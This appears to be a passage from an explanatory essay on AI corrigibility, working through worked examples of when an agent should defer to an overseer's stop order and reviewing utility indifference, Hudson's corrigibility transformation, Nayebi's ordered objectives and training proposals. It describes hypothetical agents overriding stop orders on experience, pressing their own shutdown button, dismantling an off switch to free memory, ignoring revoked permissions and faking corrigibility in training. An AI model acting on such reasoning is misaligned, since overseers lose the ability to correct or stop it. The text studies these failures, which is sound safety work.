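Keeping the agent permanently aware that its model may leave something out seems like a remedy. If the agent always assigns the catch-all a probability of at least 10%, deference still gains 3r after the agent has learned everything else. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, by contrast, defers to its mentor less over time.

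This remedy has two weaknesses. First, the agent will give up at most 3r to defer. If r is 80%, that limit is 2.4, so the agent acts alone when waiting for an answer would lose it 3. Second, after watching the overseer veto a thousand plans, the agent may learn to predict her objections without understanding them. If its guesses catch a share s of the problems and the overseer catches all of those and more, the agent gains only 3(r − s) by asking her. As s approaches r, the agent is fully updated again, even though it still doesn't know what the problems are.

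An agent that used its predictions in this way would be relying on its model of the overseer, which may also have gaps. *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, describes an agent that allows for this. The agent would reason as if it were incomplete and an outside force were trying to complete it, and it would treat the possibility of being wrong as something that "isn't just one more kind of uncertainty to be summed over". After calculating how the overseer would correct it, the agent would acknowledge that this calculation could be mistaken too, and let her look for herself.

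The agent accounts for a catch-all by multiplying its utility by its probability and adding the result to the rest of its expected-utility sum. This can make deference worthwhile in a particular case, but it does not make the agent distrust the sum. Soares and colleagues wanted a system that "understands that it may be flawed", similar to Arbital's agent, and wrote in 2015 that nobody was close to formalising one. A mathematical version would need to include a reason for the agent to keep doubting its conclusion after accounting for that doubt. Without such a reason, permanent awareness of unawareness seems in many cases to postpone the problem without solving it.

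### When obeying might be the mistake

The agent may also have overlooked reasons not to stop. Soares and colleagues mention an agent controlling heavy machinery on a building site, where an immediate halt could endanger people nearby. If both acting and stopping can have unforeseen bad effects, one might expect these effects to cancel out.

The unforeseen harms of acting and of stopping usually don't cancel out, because an order to stop is evidence that acting would be harmful. With r at 80% and q at 5%, deference gained 1.95. If stopping itself had a 10% chance of an unforeseen loss of 30, the gain would fall only to about 1.6. Most of the benefit remains because the overseer tends to give the order when she has seen something wrong. Much more dangerous stops could remove that benefit, so it makes sense to prepare a safe way to stop in advance. The argument also supports obeying orders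 to stop more strongly than orders to act. If the operator tells the disk agent to delete the folder, the possibility of an unforeseen harm is a reason to check before obeying.

A different objection is that experience may justify more confidence. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet. After n similar tasks without a surprise, it puts the chance of one on the next task at 1/(n + 2). After 48 tasks, that is 2%, just low enough for the agent to override an order to stop in the earlier example. The agent could defend this as an honest response to the evidence.

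But the same record is also evidence about the overseer. If she has never stopped one of those 48 tasks, it is unreasonable to keep assuming that she stops 5% of good actions by mistake. If the agent estimates her error rate by the same rule, it gets 2% for that too. Both estimates fall together as the record grows, so when she orders a stop, the chance of a real problem is always about 44%, and carrying on is worth about −8. The agent should therefore obey however long its record is.

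The agent may still be right to ask less often. After 98 tasks without a surprise, asking permission for the next one gains at most 0.24 and takes the overseer's time. An experienced agent can therefore stop asking about routine work and still obey whenever somebody objects. This holds only if the overseer has been paying attention, because otherwise her silence is no evidence of how often she gives mistaken orders.

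The hardest objection to answer is that overseers may have the same gaps as the agent. An operator might catch 80% of all problems but only 20% of those the agent has missed, because the operator and the agent learned the job from the same manual. Only the 20% matters for deference. With q still at 5%, the gain falls from 1.95 to 0.15. Where nobody has conceived of the danger, as with the greenhouse effect in early industry, the gain falls below zero. An overseer with different knowledge, such as the colleague who made the files, may be more useful than one who is better at the agent's own job.

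In games where the person and the agent each see only part of the situation, telling the person more, or the agent less, can weaken the agent's incentive to wait. Nayebi's 2026 workshop paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, cites this result from Garber and colleagues.

### Making corrigibility the target

In all these calculations, whether the agent obeys depends on its own estimates, which its overseer may need to correct. Some researchers instead try to specify corrigibility directly, so that an agent will accept correction even when it is certain of its plan.

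An early approach, utility indifference, compensates the agent for being shut down with exactly the utility it would otherwise have expected. The agent then has no reason to give up anything to prevent a shutdown, but Soares and colleagues found that it may have a reason to cause one. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails, it stays on only when the coin lands heads. The compensation for a shutdown on tails is then 10, which raises the value of the plan from 5 to 10. The agent would also give up nothing to make sure that machines it builds obey shutdown orders.

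*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts by giving the agent a way to reject corrections without penalty. For each action, the agent predicts how well its original goal would turn out if it rejected them. Its immediate reward is that prediction, whether or not it accepts corrections, plus a small bonus if it does. The agent cares only about this immediate reward, so it gains nothing by protecting its future.

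Suppose an action is worth 10, the overseer would stop it half the time, unplugging the off switch lowers the payoff by 1, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Value after Hudson's change |
|---|---|---|
| Act and accept corrections | 5 | 10.1 |
| Act and reject corrections | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug the switch and accept corrections | 9 | 9.1 |
| Unplug the switch and reject corrections | 9 | 9 |

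The agent prefers to reject corrections before the change and to accept them afterwards. Hudson proves that the change works for any goal that does not include avoiding correction for its own sake, and that it does not affect performance when no correction comes. Two experiments in simple grid worlds gave the expected behaviour. Hudson notes that the off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to do what a person wants. Hudson's result does not require this, so it would also apply to an agent with the wrong goal or a closed model.

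But the agent only accepts corrections and does not seek them. A disk agent with this kind of goal would delete the folder at once unless somebody objected first. It also places no value on the off switch, so it would dismantle the switch if that freed memory worth 0.5. This is why Hudson says that designers must ensure the agent loses value by disrupting the correction channel. An agent with gaps in its model could also break the channel by accident, for example by deleting a file that the operator's stop command needs.

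Nayebi's design gives the agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority: defer to the overseer, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do the task. In the off-switch game, the weight on deference is large enough to outweigh everything the task could offer, so the agent waits whether or not it is certain that U is 10, and whether or not the overseer is reliable. Nayebi also extends the guarantees to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents, and puts an upper limit on the chance of failure if the agent has learned its objectives slightly wrong.

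Nayebi proves that being corrigible and doing good are logically independent, so a corrigible agent can still do harm. To guarantee that Nayebi's agent is beneficial on average, the overseer has to stop it whenever acting has a lower expected value than stopping, given what she has observed. Even an attentive overseer may fail to do this if she is unaware of a danger. Telling the truth doesn't fully solve the problem, because the disk agent can truthfully report that deleting the data will free 50 gigabytes while being unaware that it is the only copy. The penalty for large effects may also miss some harms, because it measures effects against a list of other objectives and doesn't penalise a harm that affects none of them.

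### Training a model to accept correction

Neither design says how to get a language model to have these objectives. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training a model to have only one goal, keeping its principal able to understand, direct and correct it. In one example, an agent finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether somebody left it open on purpose. The agent closes the door and tells the person, because food chilled by mistake can easily be warmed later, while food left in an open refrigerator may spoil.

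To choose this way, the agent doesn't need to estimate what the person wants or how bad an unknown outcome would be. It only has to judge which mistake she could put right. But it can misjudge that if it doesn't know which things are hard to replace. The disk agent might think a deleted folder is as easy to restore as a closed door is to open. Potham and Harms set out a research plan, with no results yet, that includes testing whether a trained model follows new instructions that conflict with old ones and whether corrigibility lasts as models get larger.

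Researchers disagree about how reliable such training could be. A 2017 blog post, also called *Corrigibility*, argues that an agent should find it fairly easy to learn that people want it to turn off when they press the button and do not want it to lie. Such an agent shuts down because the overseer prefers it, and does not need to treat the button as evidence about anything else. Even if it is wrong about many of her other preferences, it will help her correct its mistakes, so small errors should shrink over time. But an agent that defers only because it has inferred her values may become her adversary if its model is slightly wrong. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* similarly argues that an AI that follows instructions safely can tolerate more errors than one whose values have to be safe to optimise extremely hard.

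*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, however, argues that training is likely to produce "brittle proxies", behaviour that looks corrigible in training but differs slightly from real corrigibility. The difference could become serious as the system grew more capable. A model that has learned to predict human text might also pass tests by playing the part of a corrigible AI. Arbital warns that nobody knows how to test a trained principle thoroughly enough to be sure it will hold as the system becomes more intelligent, and favours keeping specific safeguards alongside it, such as a reliable suspend button. The 2017 post is more hopeful but grants that learned corrigibility cannot protect against failures of the learning itself.

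This disagreement is partly about which gap matters most. An overseer can fix an agent's wrong idea of the task if the agent has learned to accept correction, but another order may not fix a gap in what the agent counts as correction. For example, an agent told to free 50 gigabytes of disk space may stop whenever the operator types "stop", but carry on if the operator revokes its permissions instead, treating the error messages as another obstacle to the task.
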